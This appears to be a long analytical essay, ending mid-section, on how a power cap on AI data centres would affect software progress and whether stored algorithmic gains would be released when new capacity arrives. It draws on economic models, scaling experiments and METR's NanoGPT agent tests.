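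To estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, Whitfill and Wu collected data on headcount, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, they replaced labour with compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.6. But training runs also grew, and a useful experiment may have to be close in size to the models a company is building. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

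So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was nine times its training compute. Assuming the wrong constant ratio would not distort the results, because the regression absorbs the error, but a ratio that changed over the years would. Whitfill and Wu warn that such a change could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

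In the near-frontier version, software progress depends on how many near-frontier runs a company's research compute can support. If a power cap stops both training runs and experiments from growing, that number stays the same. Taken literally, this has the odd implication that software progress would continue at its old pace, even though labour cannot replace experiments at all. A cap would slow software progress only at companies that kept enlarging their final runs by taking compute from experiments.

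Forethought estimates how much low elasticities would limit the speed of software progress. If AI research were as dependent on both inputs as American manufacturing, where one study found an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited AI labour on fixed compute could make software progress at most about six times as fast as today. An elasticity of 0.83 raises the limit to about 32 times. Forethought argues that AI research is less constrained than manufacturing because researchers can run smaller experiments, while factories have no equivalent option. It also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade without any visible slowdown in software progress. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute rises 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

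With β = 1, AI labour would have to make research about nine times as productive by the end of a two-year cap to keep software progress at its old pace, because A would be nine times higher. If AI labour could speed up research at most sixfold, progress would fall below that pace only late in the second year, and a 32-fold limit would not matter.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of substitution by asking how much research effort rises when AI models become slightly more capable, a quantity that can be measured. In their calibration the return to research is 1, so progress sustains itself on fixed hardware only if a 1% rise in software efficiency (A) raises research effort by at least 1%. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 15 points for each tenfold rise in effective compute. A 1% rise in A therefore adds only 0.065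 points, so each full point has to add about 15% to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, because they think AI gave no clear benefit at the start. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Faster staff also raise total research effort by less than their own speed-up, because research depends on experiments too.

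Below the threshold, AI help still reduces how much a hardware freeze slows software progress. A gain of 9% per point offsets a little over half of the drag from ideas getting harder to find. The table shows how much A rises in two years if it was tripling annually before the freeze and λ = β.

| Research during the two years | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat experimental compute, no AI help | 3.2 | 4.4 |
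| Experimental compute up 40% a year through newer chips | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Flat experimental compute, AI adds 9% per index point | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Flat experimental compute, AI adds 15% per index point | 9 | 9 |

The 9% is an average over a period when AI help was growing, so the latest value may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect that it is, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean AI has become much more valuable to researchers. It also means research inputs are growing faster than the calibration assumes. If A is still only tripling, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

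### Evidence from autumn 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. If Claude's share took no human time and staff moved to the rest, output would rise by about 35%. That is far below a fourfold increase, although Claude also speeds up work that people lead. The six-month increase is stronger evidence than the August share, because it suggests that an average going back to early 2025 understates the current effect of each index point. A new estimate of that effect would require Anthropic to publish how much its research sped up as the models improved.

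*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a newer estimate of the other uncertain number, the return to research. Tadepalli separates two ways in which better AI helps research on fixed hardware. A more capable system can take over more kinds of task, and a more efficient one does more work per chip on the tasks it already has. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because without new capabilities the tasks that only people can do limit progress, and without efficiency gains a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks with no extra AI labour.

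Tadepalli measures efficiency by the rate of decline in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed test score, and compares this rate with the growth of research staff. The estimated return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability, based on METR's time horizons, is 3.45. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating this share as a probability. The return for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency's growth rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

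A return of 1.07 would lower the 15% threshold only to about 14%. The ends of the interval would put the threshold at about 6% and 34%, so the 9% estimate could be above or below it. The conversion is rough because Tadepalli measures the compute needed to run models, while Cunningham and colleagues measure the compute needed to train them.

Tadepalli's calculation also overestimates software progress under a power cap, because it leaves out limits on experimental and training compute. With those limits, an explosion would occur in fewer than 49% of the simulations. The evidence up to autumn 2026 therefore fits a freeze in which software progress slows, but by less than in the version without AI help. It does not rule out a freeze in which software progress keeps its old pace.

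### Just before the new capacity arrives

At the end of a strict two-year freeze, a developer without AI help has software 3.2 to 4.4 times as efficient as at the start. With AI help at 9% a point, it is about 5 to 6 times as efficient. Training runs have not grown, so effective compute has risen by the same factor, whereas it would have risen 182-fold on the old trend. Software is improving at between a third and two thirds of its old rate.

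All these models treat A as a single number that applies to training runs of any size, so they estimate how much software progress happens during a cap but not how much of it developers can already use. AI help probably raises the usable share, because developers can run checks that need little compute within a power cap. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making a trained model run faster, and least where it takes a lot, as in new model architectures.

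## What a sudden rise in capacity would release

Suppose the two-year freeze ends and a company's new power arrives on a single day. The company had no AI help and β was 1, so its algorithmic efficiency, A, has grown 3.2-fold, while its training compute, T, is still 1. Suppose also that T tripled every year before the freeze, as A did. Without the freeze T would now be 9, and the new capacity raises it to that level at once. How far capability jumps then depends on how much of the software gain the smaller runs already used.

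### Two formulas for capability

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give two formulas, one conventional and one deliberately extreme. The conventional one is:

C = A × T

C is capability, on a scale that would be proportional to training compute if software didn't change. Researchers usually can't observe A, so they estimate it as C divided by T, the part of the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. In this formula, a software improvement multiplies capability by the same factor in a run of any size. During the freeze, each improvement goes into the next model of the old size, so capability rises from 1 to 3.2. The release then raises capability ninefold, from 3.2 to 29, and all of that increase comes from hardware.

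The extreme formula is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Software gains count in full while the run is large enough to use them, and gains beyond that point add nothing. A overtakes T on the first day of the freeze, so capability stays at 1 for two years while A rises to 3.2. On release, T rises to 9, A becomes the smaller of the two, and capability jumps from 1 to 29.

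Both formulas put capability at 29 after the jump, compared with 81 without the freeze. Capability grew ninefold a year on the old trend, so the company is still almost six months behind. The formulas differ in how much progress was visible during the freeze, so one gives a ninefold jump and the other a 29-fold jump. At the old pace, the ninefold jump would take a year and the 29-fold jump about 18 months. At the pace of the last weeks of the freeze, the ninefold jump would take more than six years, and no amount of time would produce the 29-fold jump, because visible progress had stopped. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the jumps are roughly 14 and 22 points.

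Only software gains that need larger runs can pile up during a shortage. If the 3.2-fold gain splits equally into a 1.8-fold gain that works at any size and a 1.8-fold gain that needs larger runs, capability has risen 1.8-fold when the new power arrives, and the release then multiplies it by 16.

Cunningham and colleagues reject the conventional formula as a description of the past, because experiments show that software progress has favoured large runs. They offer the other formula only as an extreme case. It also depends on the example's starting point, chosen for convenience, in which the software exactly fits the size of the run. If runs were already larger than the software needed, A could rise for some time before any unused gain built up.

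### Smaller steps and leaky caps

Real increases in capacity are much smaller than ninefold, and under the extreme formula a small increase releases only part of the accumulated software gains. While T is below A, capability equals T squared, so extra hardware raises capability both by adding compute and by unlocking software gains.

| Rise in training compute | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
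|---|---|---|
| 1.43-fold | 3.2 to 4.6 | 1 to 2.0 |
| Threefold | 3.2 to 9.6 | 1 to 9 |
| Ninefold | 3.2 to 29 | 1 to 29 |

A 1.43-fold rise in capacity, the size of OpenAI's two 2026 expansions at Abilene, would double capability under the extreme formula and leave a 2.2-fold software gain unused until the next expansion. A company that adds capacity in many such steps gets the stored gains a part at a time.

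Newer chips would also allow some growth under the cap. On the same power supply, they would raise T to about 2 after two years, when A would be about 4.1. Under the extreme formula, capability would already have reached 3.8, so a release that took T to 9 would multiply it by about 10 instead of 29. The stored part of that jump would be a factor of 2.1.

A company can use up its stored software gains before the power arrives. If it moves compute from experiments into final training runs, as in the earlier example, T rises to 4 and A reaches only 2.5. The run is now larger than the software needs, so both formulas give the same capability, about 10, and new capacity would add only the gains from more hardware.

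### The aftershock

The new power also increases experimental compute, E. If the company divides its new capacity as it divided the old, E jumps from 1 to 9 on the same day. With λ = β = 1, the growth rate of A is proportional to E divided by A. That ratio was 1 before the freeze and is now 9 ÷ 3.2, so software improves about 2.8 times as fast as it did on the old trend. It improves faster because E is back where it would have been without the freeze, while the company has used up fewer of the easy ideas.

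If E then triples every year as before, A after t years is:

A = 3.2 + 9 × (3^t − 1)

A is about 21 after one year, compared with 27 on the old trend, and 75 after two years, compared with 81. The gap stays at 5.8, which becomes a smaller share of both numbers as they grow. At first, A doubles in a little over three months instead of the usual seven and a half.

If T also triples in the year after the release, effective compute reaches about 570 by the end of that year, against 729 on the old trend, which leaves the company only about six weeks behind. Effective compute therefore jumps on the day of the release, then grows about 20-fold over the next year instead of ninefold. This faster growth appears under both formulas, so even a company with no stored software would have a period of unusually fast progress.

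The size of the aftershock depends on the exponents. With λ = β = 0.5, software at first improves only 1.4 times as fast as normal, and A is about 18 after a year. There is no aftershock in the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, because research and training compute both rise ninefold at the release and the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change. But software never slowed in that version, so A is already 9. Under the extreme formula, capability would jump from 1 to 81 and close the whole gap in one step.

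How much AI helps research depends on how capable the models are. With AI adding an estimated 9% to research effort per index point, A rose to 4.7 over a two-year freeze, but only because models kept improving. Under the extreme formula they don't improve, so AI help adds nothing and A stays at 3.2. It is therefore hard to have both a large hidden stock and strong AI help during the shortage. After the release, the new model would be about 22 points better, which at 9% a point would multiply research effort more than sixfold and prolong the aftershock.

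All these calculations leave out training time. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this in their own version of the model, which assumes that new compute, better algorithms and better AI models arrive together, though training alone puts some delay between them.

### Three uses of new capacity

A company can use new capacity to run more copies of its existing models, more experiments or larger training runs. The jump to 29 needs a larger training run, which takes the longest of the three to produce benefits.

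New capacity lets a developer run more copies of its models immediately. When Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1, it expected to have the chips there "within the month", according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). But Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that paying users of its coding tool could do twice as much work in each five-hour period, starting that same day. It credited the increase to this deal and other recent ones.

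Running more copies of a model doesn't make it more capable, and new capacity used this way would release few saved-up software gains. Cunningham and colleagues treat the efficiency of running models as separate from the efficiency of training them. A change that lets a finished model run on less compute usually helps on existing machines, so companies adopt it during the shortage. Nine times the hardware would then run about nine times as many copies.

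Those copies could do research, but Cunningham and colleagues report evidence from METR that suggests extra copies alone soon run out of ideas. METR set an AI agent to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's results come from a single run on one small problem, so they are weak evidence about newer models or harder research.

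Experiments can start within days, and small ones finish quickly. Users benefit later, when a company builds the results into a new model. Denain and Wu allowed for this lag by matching research spending to the models released one quarter later. They also note that research uses chips less fully than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Nine times the hardware may therefore give somewhat less than nine times the experiments, at least until researchers have enough work ready to fill the machines.

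Large training runs take months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that a company would do better to wait for improved software and chips than to start a run that would last more than about nine months.

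The same logic shortens runs after a release. Epoch AI's central estimate of the limit on run length, 8.6 months, equals one year divided by the combined growth rate of software (threefold a year) and chip performance per dollar (1.35-fold a year). If software improves 2.8 times as fast as usual, the limit falls to about three and a half months, then rises again as the aftershock fades. A three-month run that starts on release day uses software with A at 3.2 and produces a model at 29. A run of the same length that starts three months later uses A at 6 and T at 12, and produces a model at about 70. Developers would have a reason to hold back part of the new capacity for the later run, or to train a smaller model first.

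A developer could shorten the wait for its first large model in two ways. Epoch AI believes that, with some engineering effort, a company can add new chips to a run already under way, so a developer that knows when its new chips will have power could start early on its old ones. It could also prepare by training models at intermediate sizes. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10^28 operations would go better for a developer that had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, though it doesn't know how much better. A company that goes straight from 1 to 9 lacks that practice, and its first large run may fall short of 29.

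### Whether a stock would form

All the jumps larger than ninefold depend on the assumption that a company short of compute still finds methods that help only in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this, because such a company has little reason to look for those methods and no way to validate them. They suggest that if it could find them anyway, researchers might already know which designs lead to superintelligence and lack only the compute to use them.

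Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, based on their study of past progress. Researchers can't easily identify a scale-dependent method without committing a lot of compute, so limited compute makes such methods harder to discover as well as use. If most gains come from such methods, they expect energy constraints to slow software progress substantially.

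But testing an idea for the first time takes far less compute than proving that it works at full scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations is growing about 2.5-fold a year. By 2028 a typical one of these would take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s, which is still 10 to 100 times less than companies used to train a frontier model in 2025.

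Under a power cap, any leading company would still have far more compute than that. But Barnett counted only the compute used in the paper that introduced each idea, and warns that later tests at scale often need much more. The count also omits failed experiments.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suggests that researchers can probably spot methods that will work at scale from experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are small for a leading company but large by the standards of a few years ago. This is a judgement, and Josephson offers no measurements of how often researchers choose the right methods from such experiments. But it does explain how Forethought can be right that software progress held up while near-frontier experiments became rarer.

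At least one method did go largely unused until models grew. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. It appeared in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. Its benefits became clear only later, and developers then used it in large models such as Google's PaLM. The delayed gain was lower memory use, though, rather than a more capable model for the same training compute.

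A capped company would therefore probably build up a list of promising candidates, with little proof that any of them work. Once new capacity arrived, it would have to test them at the larger scale, drop some and check that the rest work together. The accumulated gain would arrive over several months instead of all at once, and it would be smaller than the separate results suggest.

If developers found no large-run methods and gained nothing else during the shortage, A would still be 1 on release day. Capability would jump only from 1 to 9, entirely because of hardware. But the easy ideas would still be available, and with nine times the experiments, software would improve nine times as fast as normal. A would reach 3.2 in about ten weeks and 19 after a year, close to the 21 in the case with a full stock. With λ = β = 0.5, software would start at three times its normal pace and take about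 seven months to make up the gains of a two-year freeze. The validation objection therefore removes much of the jump on release day, but most of the missing software progress follows within months.

In a long shortage, researchers might also turn to methods suited to small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past progress may have favoured large runs because compute was growing quickly and researchers looked for methods that would work well at the next size. Barnett finds it plausible that strict limits on compute would shift research towards methods that need less compute.

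The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides a partial test of whether software gains build up during a shortage, because American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek used its software gains as soon as it had them, so they did not build up. Josephson notes, however, that its most important methods work best at large scale. DeepSeek pursued these methods despite the chip shortage, and some of their value may still depend on larger runs.

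If research does turn to small runs, the software gains show up during the shortage, and new capacity adds only the hardware factor, raising capability from 3.2 to 29. The rise could be smaller, because algorithms that suit a model the size of GPT-2 might suit GPT-4 badly, as Whitfill and Wu point out. If the methods a company developed during the shortage lost half their value in a run nine times as large, capability would rise from 3.2 to only 14.

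A company that knows when its new site will get power might spend the first year of a two-year freeze on methods for small runs and the second on methods for the new site. Users would see a 2.1-fold software gain in the first year, but the second year's 1.5-fold gain would not reach them until the new site opened. Capability would then rise about 14-fold, with a factor of 1.5 from the stored software and 9 from the hardware.

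## Experiments on whether software gains depend on scale

How much software progress a developer could store up during a power cap depends on how the value of its new methods changes with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran the most direct public test, trying to explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If those gains did not depend on scale, small models trained with old and new methods should show most of them. The small models showed a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to only 76-fold.

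### Removing one improvement at a time

The team started with a very small Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It had 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate for each version, and measured the compute needed to reach a pretraining loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

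Changing how and where the network rescales its internal signals gave the largest single gain in algorithmic efficiency, 1.87-fold. A better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

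Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to Transformers from an older design, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the measured gain was about two thirds of the predicted one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the original Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes. Under a power cap, a developer would estimate the value of its untried methods from separate small tests, and would probably overestimate their combined gain in the same way. If the same ratio held, methods predicted to give a 3.2-fold gain would deliver about 2.2-fold.

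### A gap that widens with size

The 7.9-fold figure compares a modern Transformer with an LSTM, a leading type of language model before Transformers appeared in 2017. To see whether the gap depends on size, the team trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. From every loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The rest falls as a power of compute:

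loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−α)

The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer benefits more from each increase in compute. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target of 4.4.

The Transformer needs runs about 27 times as large to reach the harder target. Its advantage grew 3.7-fold over that range, or roughly as the 0.39th power of run size. At that rate, a run nine times as large increases the advantage 2.4-fold.

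The smaller changes showed almost no such pattern. Undoing four post-2017 changes at once lowered α only from 0.093 to 0.089, and changing the optimiser also made little difference. This agrees with the check on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, where a single slope fitted both families.

But a widening gap between an old method and a current one doesn't mean that software gains are building up for later release. Developers already use Transformers, so the growing advantage over LSTMs is part of the normal return to larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues find that if a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to grow about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Only methods that researchers find during the power cap can add to the jump when new power arrives.

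A power cap would not have hidden even a discovery as large as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their fits and estimated its advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. If a cap had held runs at that size, the first Transformer would have shown this gain immediately. A ninefold increase in compute when the cap lifted would then have raised the gain to about 180-fold.

### A mistake that small runs could not reveal

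The second large scale-dependent change corrected an error about how to use extra compute, which can go towards more parameters, more training text or both. The Kaplan scaling law, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, favours parameters. Under this law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and the training data 1.9 times as large. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2-fold each, and this became known as the Chinchilla rule. Later studies traced the error to the small size of the original models, an incomplete count of their parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

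Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla rule is right and derived a formula for the compute that the Kaplan rule wastes. The table shows values calculated from this formula.

| Compute of a run under the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Compute used, as a multiple of what the Chinchilla rule needs |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

The two rules give almost the same result in the range the OpenAI researchers tested, so experiments there gave little reason to doubt the first rule. The waste appears only in runs about a hundred times larger.

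A company leaving a power cap could run into a similar problem. Suppose it had followed the Kaplan rule in runs of 10^22 operations and then did one nine times as large. The waste would double, and effective compute would rise only 4.3-fold. The company could recover the loss once it found the error. But because nobody knew about the error when the new capacity arrived, the correction would not count as part of a stock of software gains built up under the cap. It would count towards the fast progress in the months afterwards. The practical value of the correction is uncertain because it is unclear which rule many developers followed.

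### The 88% share and its limits

To compare these changes with the historical record, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the size of a typical notable model in 2023 on the trend they use. At that scale, the total gain since LSTMs is 3,360-fold. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by the Kaplan rule gives 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which the team uses because the gains multiply. The total is still 6.5-fold short of the 22,000-fold estimate. The team thinks data, tokenisers or many small innovations might explain the gap.

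Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation to the size at which the 88% applies spans five orders of magnitude, and the dependence on scale could change over that range. The team tested the sensitivity of its result by changing the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two changes made up most of it in every case, so their large share is more certain than the total. More tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

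The 88% also covers only pretraining methods up to 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach models to reason. Forethought thinks this training is probably scale-dependent, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before a developer can reward its successes, but finds no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI likewise thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

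The 88% figure describes a decade in which the compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and it depends on two rare changes. It is therefore not an estimate of what a company would store during a cap. If such changes came at random, at a rate of two in eleven years, a two-year cap would have about a 30% chance of including at least one. But two cases are a weak basis for a rate, and other methods may belong on the list.

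Mixture-of-experts, in which each piece of text activates only part of the model, is one candidate for a software gain that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with run size. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, so their estimates differ widely.

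Forethought also estimates how fast software would have improved on fixed compute, using an earlier version of the MIT paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so progress would have been much slower in a period without a change of that size.

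### Better data as another explanation

Epoch AI doubts that scale-dependence explains all software gains. At its best guess of tenfold progress a year, software would have improved about a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms are fairly similar. Better training data could account for much of the difference. Developers now filter and rewrite web text, generate synthetic examples and spend billions of dollars on data. They can also train one model on another's output. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Capabilities also improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that need larger runs do.

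If data is the main source of progress, fewer unused software gains build up during a power cap, because developers can use better data in the training runs they already have power for. But data methods can depend on scale too. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce, but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A company that refined its filters during a cap might have to abandon them once it has more compute.

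Direct tests of other methods are scarce. Josephson and colleagues added three improvements to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and found a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. They had expected all three to work at any size. They tested only one method that they classed as dependent on scale, multi-query attention. A commenter on Josephson's essay objected that they measured its effect on training, although it is meant to reduce the cost of running finished models. The tests confirm that some improvements do not depend on scale, but the claim that the largest ones do rests on the team's survey of earlier research.

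### How often companies measure progress

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependence makes software progress on fixed hardware slower than past data suggest, and argues that the size of the correction depends on how those data were collected. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture-of-experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If researchers discover it while runs are small but measure its value only after compute has grown a thousandfold, they record the fourfold gain. A company whose compute had stayed fixed would have gained far less.

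Measuring more often makes the error smaller. In a second made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses from rumours of tenfold yearly gains that companies do compare methods over short periods like this, in which case scale-dependence would inflate their figures only slightly.

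The argument is about how to interpret past progress, and it is less reassuring about a power cap. In the second example, a factor of 1.33 (3.3 divided by 2.5) from the year's software work appears only in a run three times as large. Normally the company does that larger run within the year and gets the gain, but under a cap it has to wait. If the gain kept growing with run size at the same rate, new capacity that allowed runs nine times as large would deliver a factor of 1.8 from one year of software work.

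### AI agents on a fixed task

The scaling experiments compare finished methods, so they give little evidence about how well researchers, human or AI, find new ones while hardware is fixed. The contest to train NanoGPT quickly comes closer to testing this. Contestants must reach a set loss on eight H100 chips and can change almost anything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) used the contest to define an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement and below which the agent achieves more.

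METR had six AI models try to improve on the contest's March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, with up to $10,000 each over five days. Experiments, for which the agents had 32 H100s, accounted for 70–90% of the cost in most runs. At the estimated human cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, $10,000 would buy about 4%. The best agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%, and their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no gains that held up when METR repeated the tests. The contest's maintainer judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's worth keeping, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

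The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. For Opus 4.8 it falls to $120 if people need to spend only $1,000 for a 1% gain, and rises to $14,400 if they need to spend $10,000. METR also thinks its setup wasted compute, though it expects a cheaper one would not have raised the maximum gain much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test leaves out the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 hits fewer dead ends and checks its own work more reliably.

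The human results may be more relevant to a power cap. Two leading contestants spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on compute across all their entries, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Each further 1% gain also took about the same amount of labour while the training speed doubled. In the idea-production equation, that corresponds to a β close to 0, which would mean software kept improving at its old pace through a freeze. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its figures for human effort rely on two interviews and an AI model's estimates.

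NanoGPT cannot show whether gains build up, because contestants can test each change in minutes and every successful one helps immediately. A method that helps only in large models would look useless. METR notes that in pretraining at the largest scale, developers may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before they learn whether a method works. But methods developed on small tasks sometimes transfer to larger ones. Researchers invented the optimiser Muon for NanoGPT, and developers have since adopted it widely.

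### How much could be stored

The measured growth rates allow a rough estimate of the stock. The table shows how much more valuable a new method would become with larger runs if researchers had found it during the cap and already used it at the capped size. These figures exclude the gain from the extra hardware itself.

| Improvement | Runs 1.43 times as large | Runs 3 times as large | Runs 9 times as large |
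|---|---|---|---|
| Four small changes to the Transformer | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| One year of software work in Davidson's made-up example | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| A change like the one from LSTMs to Transformers | 1.15 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

When new power raises training compute ninefold after the two-year freeze, effective compute would therefore jump about 10- to 21-fold, compared with 29-fold under the extreme formula min(A, T) × T. Reaching the top of that range would require a discovery as important as the Transformer during the freeze. For an expansion like OpenAI's at Abilene, the stored part would be at most about 15%.

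Gains from methods that do nothing below a certain size could exceed these figures, because their value does not grow smoothly with scale. Reasoning training may be one such method. Forethought argues that larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to recognise, since even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a huge margin. Other methods would help less than expected. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is quoted by Epoch AI as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

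AI companies could replace most of these estimates with one comparison, which Davidson asks them to publish. A company would train models with last year's methods and with its newest ones, at both last year's scale and this year's, and report the efficiency gain at each scale. If the gains were equal, they wouldn't depend on scale, and none would build up during a shortage. If the gain were larger at this year's scale, the difference would show how fast unreleased gains could build up. A company under a cap could run the same comparison at three or four smaller scales and check whether the gain was still rising at the largest.

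Companies may already have much of this information, since they train series of small models before a large one. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for publishing such data. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside companies among the biggest unknowns, but a single growth rate would not show whether software gains depend on scale.

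Comparing companies' existing methods would not show whether researchers who are short of compute look for methods that need more of it. One of the experiments proposed in the forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* could help test this by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams. A company could then run every team's best methods at full size and see whether the teams with small budgets had found any that improve with scale.

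## A possible real case: the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI may already have applied a backlog of software gains, though a power shortage did not cause the backlog. Its base models, the models produced by the first stage of training, hardly improved between early 2023 and late 2025, then improved quickly during 2026. One explanation is that two years of research accumulated while the company had trouble training larger models, and that it then applied all of that research within a few months.

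### What a base model's loss measures

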